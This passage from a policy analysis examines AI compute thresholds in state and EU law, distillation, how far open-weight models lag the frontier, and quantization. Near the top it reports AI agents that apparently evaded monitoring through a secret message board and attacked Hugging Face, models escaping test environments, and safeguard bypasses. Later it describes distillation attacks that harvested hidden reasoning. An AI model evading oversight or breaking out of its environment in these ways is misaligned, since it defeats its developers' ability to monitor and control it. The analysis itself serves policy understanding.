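- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
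- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Unless the break-in injured someone or did enormous damage, only the last of these could apply. A secret message board looks like an attempt to get around monitoring, but OpenAI could argue that the agents never deceived the company itself, or that the episode did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe.

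Whether the model had been released should not have mattered. The law's definition of a frontier model doesn't require a release, and the California Legislature's digest of the bill describes a duty to report assessments of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models. The developer's size should not have mattered either. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, any frontier developer must report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

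SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill also set its threshold at 10^26 operations, so if the OpenAI model fell short of that figure, SB 1047 would most likely not have covered it either. SB 1047 did define an incident more broadly, including cases where a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of serious harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Wiener's complaint therefore makes more sense as a criticism of SB 53's harm test than of its compute threshold.

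The break-in is therefore weaker evidence for a lower threshold than McCandlish suggests. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the law would have been more likely to cover the model, and OpenAI would have owed the public more information about it, but OpenAI might still have had no duty to report the break-in.

California's review proposes wider incident reporting, independent testing during training as well as before release, and baseline standards for all AI companies. Because those standards would apply to every company, any one compute figure would matter less. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the results in November, after what it describes as dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Two days earlier, the state had sued OpenAI, alleging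 that an attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

### What a count of training compute leaves out

A training total covers the compute that went into one model, but it omits much of the compute developers use elsewhere to improve that model.

Distillation is the simplest case. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, then uses its outputs to train a smaller one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The smaller model gains much of the larger one's ability, but its own training compute is well below 10^26 FLOP. The state laws count the compute used for later changes to a model, but they don't mention the compute used to train the larger model it learned from.

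This may help explain Anthropic's figures. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 might be partly distilled from the larger Mythos 5. If several models learned from one very large model, each could be below 10^26 even though the developer couldn't have made any of them without a much larger training run.

Synthetic data, meaning training text or problems that a model has written, raises the same difficulty. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token. Running a model takes about two. Suppose a model the same size as the new one writes the training data, and the developer throws away nine tokens in every ten because they aren't good enough. For each token that the developer keeps, the older model has written ten, so

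compute to generate the data ÷ compute to train on it = (10 × 2) / 6 ≈ 3.3

For a model with a training total of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, producing the training data would then have taken another 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. A recital of the EU AI Act counts this compute, but the state laws don't list it. A regulator who wanted to include it would also have to decide how to divide it among models trained on the same data.

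In reinforcement learning, something has to score the model's attempts. A simple program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but another AI model, known as a reward model, often scores essays and long pieces of office work. Training the reward model takes compute, and so does running it on millions of attempts. A developer could reasonably argue that at least the compute used to train the reward model belongs to a different model.

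Reinforcement learning compute counts toward the legal thresholds, but a FLOP of it can add much more or much less capability than a FLOP of pretraining. The figures that 机器之心 takes from Kaplan's essay give some idea of how much capability can change when pretraining stays nearly the same. The scores use Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Each company measures loss on its own text, so losses are comparable only within a company.

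| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, with almost no improvement in pretraining loss. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called its largest model when it was released in 2025, had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points lower than o3. Kaplan argues from this comparison against a limit based on pretraining loss, because it would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. A limit on pretraining compute could easily have the same flaw. A limit on total compute would work better, but only if the developer reported all the compute it used for reinforcement learning.

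The relationship between pretraining loss and capabilities has also shifted in the other direction. METR found in November that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling roughly four to ten times faster since the start of 2026, without a similar acceleration in the capabilities index. A regulator therefore can't account for reinforcement learning just by adding a fixed bonus.

Training compute totals don't include the compute used to run the finished model. A reasoning model does better on hard problems when it has more time to work on them, and an operator can run many copies at once, as with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The capabilities of 700 cooperating agents depend partly on how much inference compute their operator provides, but the model's training total is the same whether the operator runs one copy or 1,200.

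These omissions make it harder to know what McCandlish's disclosure means. If Anthropic's totals are low because its training methods are better, other developers who learn those methods will need less compute too. If they are low because the company moved compute into teachers, synthetic data and experiments, a newcomer would still need a large cluster to do the same work. Kaplan describes both, with better algorithms as the main cause. A law that counts only the final run's compute misses the model either way, but controls on access to chips would lose much less of their effectiveness if the compute was moved.

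### The dispute over 10^25

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called 10^26 FLOP a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers. According to IT之家, McCandlish argues that a rule based only on 10^26 can miss highly capable models, and that this problem will get worse as AI takes over more of the research into algorithms. Progress could then speed up without much larger training runs. McCandlish also wants regulators to look at what models can do and how much AI is accelerating research.

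The California Legislature foresaw part of this problem. Its findings in *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Anthropic's figures show that compute thresholds can also miss models at the frontier.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that it would impose costs on smaller firms and independent developers that the best-funded labs could absorb more easily. He put leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, so the rule would reach developers of much less capable systems.

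McCandlish's disclosure, four days later, undermines the second part of this argument. Some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is less than ten times the proposed threshold and possibly below it. Sacks's figure may still be right for the largest models at some companies, but a legislature that relied on it would greatly overestimate the margin between frontier models and the threshold.

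The objection about small firms is harder to dismiss. At the rental prices used earlier, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $12.5 million, which is too much for hobbyists and nearly all university groups, but a well-funded start-up could afford it. Anthropic would address this by applying the lower threshold only to large developers. If "large" still means more than $500 million in yearly revenue, as it does in SB 53, the start-up would be exempt from the new duties. Many of the companies still covered would already have to deal with a 10^25 threshold to sell in the EU.

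The revenue test spares start-ups paperwork, but it also leaves their models unexamined. Sacks and Anthropic disagree about how much the lower threshold would burden small firms, and a revenue test settles that dispute only by exempting the small developers the legislature was worried about.

Sacks's suspicion that the rule would favour established labs also deserves some weight, since Anthropic is one of them. McCandlish says the change would affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes its training is more efficient and more of its models would become subject to regulation. This is plausible, since a rival that already trains everything above 10^26 would have no newly covered models. But the claim depends on a comparison with competitors whose training totals Anthropic can't see.

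Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would gain less time than the tenfold reduction suggests. If compute requirements fall about tenfold a year, trailing labs could match today's models below the new threshold by the end of 2027. It could cover the leading labs for much longer, because they keep training more capable models and have little reason to shrink their runs tenfold. The proposal would probably be a reasonable way to monitor a few large companies but a poor way to track any particular capability.

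### Compute as a cost

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised Singer and colleagues on their Carnegie report and has since joined OpenAI, raised a more basic objection well before Anthropic's disclosure. Compute is a cost, and companies always try to cut costs, so a threshold depends on a quantity that every developer is already working to reduce.

For years this didn't matter much, because developers spent their savings on larger runs. If a new method cut the cost of training by two-thirds, a lab competing for the best model would usually spend the same money to train a better one. Nesov's guess about Anthropic's next run fits that pattern. But McCandlish's figures show that developers can also spend the savings elsewhere. A company that spends them on experiments, or on reinforcement learning for several smaller models, may stay at the frontier while the total training compute for each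 model remains modest.

The usual reply to Ball is Heim and Koessler's point that a threshold is only a first filter, to be followed by closer tests. This is a good reason to set the threshold low, because putting a developer through an assessment of a harmless model is a smaller mistake than leaving a dangerous model unassessed.

The reply suits the EU's law better than the American ones. Under the AI Act, a developer above 10^25 FLOP can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities warrant it, so regulators can correct the filter in both directions. The laws in California, New York and Illinois make 10^26 operations part of the definition of a frontier model. State officials therefore have no power under these laws to treat a model below that figure as a frontier model, even if they know it is among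 the most capable in the world.

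## How quickly does a capability spread beyond the lab that first has it?

In 2026, the best open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) have usually matched models that the leading labs were selling two to seven months earlier. Most developers of these open-weight models have far less compute than the leading labs. A compute threshold works best for identifying the developer that first reaches a capability, usually with a very large training run. Regulators therefore have roughly two to seven months before the same capability is available from developers the threshold may not cover.

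### Weights, outputs and methods

A capability can spread from a lab through the model itself, the model's answers, or knowledge of how the lab made the model. Each saves the recipient a different amount of compute.

Anyone who gets a model's weights (its trained parameters), whether by theft or because the developer published them, can skip training. Barnett (2026) says in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which a one-gigabit connection can transfer in a little over two hours. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but according to Barnett, a single cluster of a few chips can run it. Deleting a dangerous model doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can prove to a rival government that no copy remains.

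When a lab sells access to a model, other developers can train their own models on its answers. They still need chips, but they need less compute to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a low-confidence guess that the saving is several-fold for a broad range of abilities, and probably less than tenfold. The saving can be much larger for a narrow skill such as school mathematics.

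Methods are the algorithms, data recipes and training tricks behind a model. Learning them from another lab saves a lot of compute, because labs use most of their compute on experiments, but the recipient must still carry out the training run. Methods spread when researchers change jobs, gossip, publish or work out what a rival must have done. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure program, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other labs had their own within months. Even so, Epoch AI finds that the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they still have to do their own research even though they can learn from others.

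A leaked training method lowers the compute requirement for everyone who learns it, including for capabilities that no model has reached yet. Training on another model's outputs mainly helps a developer catch up with that model.

### How distillation works

In the classic form of distillation, the model being trained (the student) learns from the probabilities of the stronger model (the teacher). A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities. Distillation adds a temperature, T, which evens the probabilities out:

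p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the teacher is completing "The capital of Australia is" and gives Canberra a score of 6, Sydney 4 and Perth 1. At temperature T = 1, the probabilities are 88%, 12% and under 1%. At T = 2, they are 69%, 25% and 6%. Ordinary training text would only show the student that the next word is Canberra. The softened probabilities also show that Sydney is a much more natural mistake than Perth, so the student gets more information from each word.

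The developer runs the same text through both models and adjusts the student to reduce

loss = α × T² × KL(teacher, student) + (1 − α) × (−ln q)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over all tokens of p_teacher × ln(p_teacher / p_student), with both sets of probabilities at temperature T. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. The second term is the ordinary training loss, where q is the probability the student gives to the correct next token at T = 1. The developer chooses α to balance the two terms. A higher temperature shrinks the adjustments from the first term by a factor of about T², which multiplying by T² offsets.

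This method needs the teacher's scores for every token, so it is mostly useful to a lab distilling its own models. Epoch AI gives the example of Meta, which trained the small and medium Llama 4 models on the outputs of a larger one called Behemoth.

An outsider who pays for access normally gets only text. The outsider sends the teacher a large number of tasks, collects the answers, throws out those that fail a check, and trains the student to reproduce the rest one token at a time:

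loss = −Σ_t ln p_student(y_t | task, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Here y_1, y_2 and so on are the tokens the teacher generated. This is the same loss developers use in pretraining, applied to the teacher's text. The answers are far more useful if they include the teacher's reasoning, because a bare result doesn't show the student how to reach it. Many developers then train the student further with reinforcement learning.

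### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

The best-documented case dates from January 2025, when the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 together with several smaller models trained on R1's written reasoning. The smaller models in the table started as models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI reports their scores and says that about 4 billion tokens of R1's output were enough to train them. The last column estimates the compute needed for a single pass over that text, using the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

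| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond | Compute for distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | – |
| 32-billion-parameter student | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP |
| 14-billion-parameter student | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP |
| 7-billion-parameter student | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP |
| 1.5-billion-parameter student | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP |

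One H100 running at 40% of peak speed would need 22 days to train the largest student on this text, at a cost of under $1,000. DeepSeek used far more compute to create the skill. Epoch AI puts R1's training at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and reinforcement learning for its precursor, R1-Zero, took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining, which implies roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP for reinforcement learning. The student therefore gained most of the teacher's skill at mathematics with about a thousandth of that compute.

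Distillation saved almost no pretraining compute. Alibaba reported using up to 18 trillion tokens to train the Qwen2.5 models. For a model with 32 billion parameters, that means up to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as R1's entire training. The distillation itself took little compute because Alibaba had already pretrained a strong student model. Such models are now free to download, so a newcomer can also skip pretraining, but only up to the level of the best open-weight model.

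Students also lose more of the skill as they get smaller. The smallest keeps 86% of the teacher's score on MATH, a set of competition problems that R1 had almost mastered, but 36% on AIME, a harder contest. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, it scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch AI would be "pretty surprised" if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities.

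### Large-scale copying in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets included coding, tool use and reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

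Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times as much text as the models distilled from R1 needed. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

In September, OpenAI also reported a campaign against its models. According to its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators had been trying since early July to extract the hidden reasoning that the models write before they answer. OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of the campaign, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no hard evidence.

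In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which came out in November, OpenAI tested how much a teacher model's hidden reasoning helps student models. It trained students from the same base model on either the exact reasoning or the summaries that customers see. Students trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, adds that these students kept their advantage after light reinforcement learning.

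Further reinforcement learning might undo defences against distillation. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, find that some defences look effective straight after distillation but fail once whoever copied the model trains the student further.

The labs say that their defences are working. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. 新智元 reports that OpenAI bans thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of accounts a week, and O'Shei reports that attempts to extract earlier reasoning in OpenAI's internal test succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. But if distillers would otherwise harvest 100 billion tokens, the cut Anthropic describes would still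 leave them with 1 to 10 billion, about what it took to distil R1. Teaching a model to do long office or coding jobs probably takes more text than teaching it contest mathematics, so the defences may help more than this comparison suggests.

Observers still disagree about whether Chinese labs depend on distillation. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) points out that Moonshot released a much stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October, after the American labs had tightened their defences. Moonshot credits the jump in its previous model, Kimi K3, to original work on architecture. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro uses K3 as its base and differs mainly in its post-training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot could also have trained it on text collected before the American labs tightened their defences. The models that Chinese labs train in 2027 will be a better test.

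Anthropic and OpenAI both have a stake in whether Chinese progress comes from copying, because they support export controls on chips, and progress that came from copying would not be evidence that those controls have failed. Anthropic also argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly argues that a student model's ability depends on its developer's own compute as well as on how many of the teacher model's outputs the developer can get.

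### What a student doesn't get

A clean test of distillation would train the same student model with and without a teacher's outputs, then score both versions on tasks unlike those outputs. Most public evidence about unfamiliar tasks is less direct and comes from comparing open-weight models with closed ones. Many open-weight models were trained partly through distillation, but their developers also tune them for popular benchmarks, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

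Open-weight models lag further behind closed models on tests that developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions.

Long tasks show a smaller difference in the same direction. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI) released in June 2026. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, it did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or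 because it couldn't keep a long plan going, and it treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations.

Lambert gives a reason to expect models trained on another model's transcripts to do worse on long tasks. Reasoning that works across many settings usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own mistakes, and transcripts can replace only some of that training. A lab trying to catch up therefore needs its own training environments and the compute to run them.

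Competitors also can't distill a model that its developer keeps internal. In November, Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored about 7 points above its best released model on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI finds that 8 points on the original index corresponded to about four months of progress in early 2026. The two scales differ, but this suggests that Anthropic's internal lead over its released models was something like three months. Competitors can't start distilling a model during that time, and published estimates of their lag don't include it.

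Withholding a model from most customers helps less if other strong models are on sale. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks on its own, only to selected organisations so they could fix their software first. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Within about five months of the announcement, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind. In Anthropic's simulated tests, attackers could get around its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. In the meantime, distillers could train on the outputs of other strong models. AISI saw a similar jump in capability in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April, and Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5 in June. The restriction gave defenders a useful head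 start, but it probably did little to delay the spread of the capability.

### How long the lag has been

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest recent estimate of the lag, comparing models on a general index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. On 4 November, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached a score that a closed model had first reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December it was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

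Open-weight models mostly lag further behind closed models on cybersecurity than they do overall. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a data study by Barry that Epoch AI published in October 2026, finds that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. However, the US government's CAISI found that GLM-5.2 had a shorter lag on cyber, where it matched a February 2026 model, than overall, where it matched a December 2025 model.

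| Estimate | Open-weight model | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General index | 175 days at release, 177 days on 3 December |
| Epoch AI | The best available, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
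| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, short tasks and long attacks | 4 and almost 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of the lag have moved in different directions. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber through most of 2025, and its figure has since fallen. On general capability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

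### Why the estimates differ

Much of the difference comes from when someone measures the lag. It grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out and shortens it. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, which Moonshot had planned for the end of July. If no other open-weight model overtook it, the lag would have grown to about 190 days by early November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro cut it to 64. Someone measuring only on release days would report a lag of two or three months, but the average over the whole period would be nearer five.

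The lag also depends slightly on which release date is used. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, tried the model through Moonshot's paid interface on 23 October, 12 days before the weights were due. Using that date shortens the lag at release from 64 days to 52. The later date is usually the right one for a regulator, because a company can monitor and cut off users of a paid service but can't recall published weights.

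Different benchmarks can also give quite different lags for the same model. By Raschka's method, Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, which put it level with a closed model from mid-May, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis, using a composite of four benchmarks from that period, finds that no open-weight model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 that December. Any fixed set of tests also becomes less useful as models approach the maximum score, because followers then appear to catch up while the leaders move on to harder work. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" for this reason.

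A developer can also choose to lag on a particular skill. Maier reports that Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. A low cyber score for such a model partly reflects Moonshot's caution, and another lab with the same methods might be less careful.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts this with Kimi K3, which arrived ten weeks later and rivalled the best American models on important benchmarks. But results on general benchmarks don't disprove a claim about hacking, and Barry's estimate for September's best open-weight model is at the lower end of Amodei's range.

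A sensible planning estimate is that a dangerous capability will spread beyond the lab four to seven months after the lab puts it on sale, though the lag could be two months when a strong open-weight model has just come out. Counted from the day the lab first has the capability, the lag also includes any time the lab kept it internal.

### Would the lag survive a takeoff?

A simple calculation shows what the present lag depends on. Suppose a follower has K times less compute than the leader, distillation cuts what it needs by a factor of s, and better methods cut the compute requirement by a factor of g each year. Ignoring the time that training takes, the follower catches up with today's leading model after

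lag = ln(K / s) / ln g years

If the compute gap is tenfold and compute requirements fall 10× a year, the planning figure used earlier, the lag would be a year without distillation. It would be about six months if distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3, and under four months if it cuts it by a factor of 5. These results are close to the measured lags, but the agreement is partly luck, because some estimates of g already include gains from distillation.

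In a takeoff, the leading lab could reduce both s and g by keeping its models and methods to itself. Without a new teacher, s falls towards 1. Without the leader's methods, g is only as large as the followers can manage alone. If g were 3× a year, the lag would grow to about two years. A lab might well choose to do this, because it could use its chips for its own research instead of serving customers, and because the faster it was progressing, the more it would lose by letting rivals copy it.

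Even if the lag stayed constant, it would represent much more progress in a takeoff. If the leader made five years of progress in five months, a follower five months behind would be five years behind at today's pace. Epoch AI expects something like this, because the labs with the most compute can run more copies of the best models on their own research. Compute requirements would then fall mainly for the leading lab. Everyone else would still need nearly as much compute as before, so a threshold designed for them would keep working for a while.

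Secrecy is a fragile protection, however, because every lab near the front must withhold its models and methods, and there are now several. According to Willison, Artificial Analysis scored the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Moonshot within five points of one another in October. If one of these companies keeps selling access, followers can train their own models on its outputs. Other labs can also rediscover a method once they know it exists, as they did with reasoning models. And if open-weight models only a few months behind the leader can do AI research too, followers will have their own takeoff, slowed mainly by their smaller supply of chips.

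Followers' dependence on the leader also helps regulators. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slowing American labs would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese labs would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal. The size of the slowdown depends on how much Chinese labs rely on copying, which the evidence from 2026 doesn't settle.

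If someone steals or publishes a model's weights, the capability spreads beyond the lab within hours. Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and the same goes for algorithmic progress. If the model could do AI research, anyone with a copy could run it to start developing better methods, without a large training run. A leaked method would take longer to have an effect because the recipient would still have to train a model. Epoch AI uses three months as an example training time, but the run could be much shorter if the compute requirement had fallen far enough.

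Secrecy also keeps regulators from noticing that the compute requirement has fallen. Anthropic, for example, kept its 2026 training totals private until December.

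## How small and how scattered can the hardware be?

A model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on one server or a few, and a single gaming graphics card can run smaller models that trail the frontier by roughly 6 to 12 months. Training is much harder to spread across scattered hardware. Google DeepMind has trained small models on separate groups of chips that exchange little data, but its largest published run of this kind used about 1/3,000 of the compute set by the 10^26 FLOP threshold, and each group had to hold a complete copy of the model. Rules aimed at large clusters are therefore much less effective at controlling the use of a finished model than at controlling its training.

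### How quantization works

Developers usually keep each of a model's weights in 16 bits, or two bytes. Quantization stores them with fewer bits. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, takes a small group of weights at a time, often 128, and finds the largest, ignoring minus signs. With 4 bits, it can represent the group with whole numbers from −7 to 7, so it sets

scale = largest weight / 7

It then divides every weight in the group by the scale, rounds to the nearest whole number, and saves the whole numbers with one copy of the scale. When the model runs, the chip multiplies each whole number by the scale to get approximately the original weight.

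Suppose a group includes the weights 0.42, −0.13, 0.05 and −0.31, and 0.42 is the largest. With 4 bits, the scale is 0.06 and the weights are saved as 7, −2, 1 and −5, which come back as 0.42, −0.12, 0.06 and −0.30. With 3 bits, the whole numbers run only from −3 to 3 and the scale rises to 0.14. The same weights then come back as 0.42, −0.14, 0 and −0.28, with the third rounded to zero.

Using small groups of weights limits the damage from outliers, because one unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for every weight that shares its scale. A 16-bit scale shared by 128 weights adds only an eighth of a bit per weight.

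Better methods correct for the rounding error. GPTQ runs sample text through the model and rounds each layer's weights in turn, adjusting the weights it hasn't yet rounded to keep the layer's output close to the original. For example, if two inputs tend to rise and fall together and rounding has raised the first input's weight by 0.01, GPTQ can lower the second's by 0.01 before rounding it. AWQ, another common method, uses sample text to find the weights that matter most to the output and rescales them so that rounding changes them less. Neither method retrains the model. If the loss is still too large, the developer can train the model further while simulating the low precision, which takes more compute.

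### How much memory a model needs

The memory for the weights is

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

A model with one trillion parameters takes 2 TB at 16 bits per parameter, 1 TB at 8 bits and 500 GB at 4 bits. A server with eight 80 GB chips has 640 GB, so it can hold only the 4-bit version, with 140 GB left for the quantization scales and working memory. Most of the working memory is the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for every token the model has read or written so the chips don't have to recompute them. Each conversation needs its own cache, which grows with the length of the text.

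The largest open-weight models no longer fit on a server of this kind. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its official description. Yotta Labs (2026), a company that sells AI computing, reports that the published weights take up 1.56 TB in a nominally 4-bit format and that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators to serve them. Even eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, with 180 GB each, would be 120 GB short of holding the weights. But 64 chips are still very few compared with a training cluster, and they would cost about $115 an hour at the rental price of $1.80 per chip-hour used earlier.

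Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its parameters are in blocks called experts, and a small router selects 16 of the 896 experts for each token, leaving 104 billion parameters active. At two operations per active parameter, processing one token takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP, 27 times less than if every parameter were used. All 896 experts must still be stored, because the next token may need a different 16.

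Mixture-of-experts models therefore suit machines with a lot of memory but modest computing power, including some laptops. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, describes how to fit DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. The model file stores most of the experts at about 2 bits per parameter and the more sensitive parts at 8.

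| Model | Parameters | Format | Weights | Hardware that holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical model | 1 trillion | 16 bits | 2 TB | 25 H100s |
| Hypothetical model | 1 trillion | 8 bits | 1 TB | 13 H100s |
| Hypothetical model | 1 trillion | 4 bits | 500 GB | 7 H100s |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | About 4 bits | 1.56 TB | 20 H100s |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 2 and 8 bits | 80.8 GB | A 128 GB laptop |
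| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 2.5 bits | 8.4 GB | One consumer graphics card |

### How much ability quantization costs

Quantizing a model to 8 bits usually reduces its accuracy too little to matter. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* that even a model with 1.5 billion parameters largely kept its accuracy at 8 bits, including when they also quantized the cache and the values passed between layers.

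With fewer bits, the result depends on the method and on the size of the model. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The table gives the average score on six reasoning benchmarks. At 16 bits, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 72.5 and the 30-billion-parameter model 74.8. No benchmark had more than 100 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little.

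| Method | 4B model, 4 bits | 4B model, 3 bits | 30B model, 4 bits | 30B model, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | 61.2 | – | 75.6 | – |
| GPTQ | 71.6 | 67.1 | 74.6 | 74.7 |
| AWQ | 73.2 | 45.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 |

Plain rounding to 4 bits lowered the smaller model's score by 11 points, and error correction recovered nearly all of them. The larger model lost almost nothing at 4 bits with any of these methods. Lotfi and colleagues also found that smaller models lost more. With 3-bit AWQ, their smallest model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, while a 14-billion-parameter model lost only about 4 points on average.

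The models that worry regulators are many times larger than any of these, so they should lose little quality at 4 bits. Some developers also train their models for low precision from the start. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work at 4 bits, so anyone who downloads the 1.56 TB file gets the model as Moonshot intended it to run.

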